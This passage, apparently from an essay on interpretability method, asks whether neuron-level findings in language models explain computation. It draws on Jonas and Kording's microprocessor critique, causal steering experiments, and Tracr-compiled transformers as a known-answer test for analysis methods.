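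The comparison is most worrying for claims about whole tasks, because a prompt determines what a language model does somewhat as a program determines what a chip does. Neurons that matter for arithmetic questions but not for social ones might carry out a general operation that only the arithmetic questions happened to require. Similarly, the "Donkey Kong transistors" would no longer seem specific to Donkey Kong if another game used the same instruction. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the operations required within each kind of question.

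Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network and change any of them exactly. This is a real advantage over brain scanning, and people often argue that it lets work on artificial networks avoid the limits of neuroscience. But it doesn't answer Jonas and Kording, who also had complete recordings and could remove any transistor, yet lacked an analysis that turned these into an account of the computation.

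The more convincing reply is that researchers can test a specific account by intervening exactly. Arora and colleagues changed a model's answer about a state's capital by steering the neurons that represent the state. This tests an intermediate step in the computation, not just whether the neurons are necessary. Evidence that a brain and a model compute in the same way would also have to show that both go through the same intermediate steps and that changing a step has the same effect in each.

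Researchers can also repeat Jonas and Kording's test on a transformer. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a program that converts simple, human-written code into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know in advance what each part does. They could run a method for finding groups on such a model to see whether it recovers the steps of the original code. Failure would be a clear reason to doubt the method, but success would not guarantee that it works on a large language model, because Tracr models are far simpler than trained ones.
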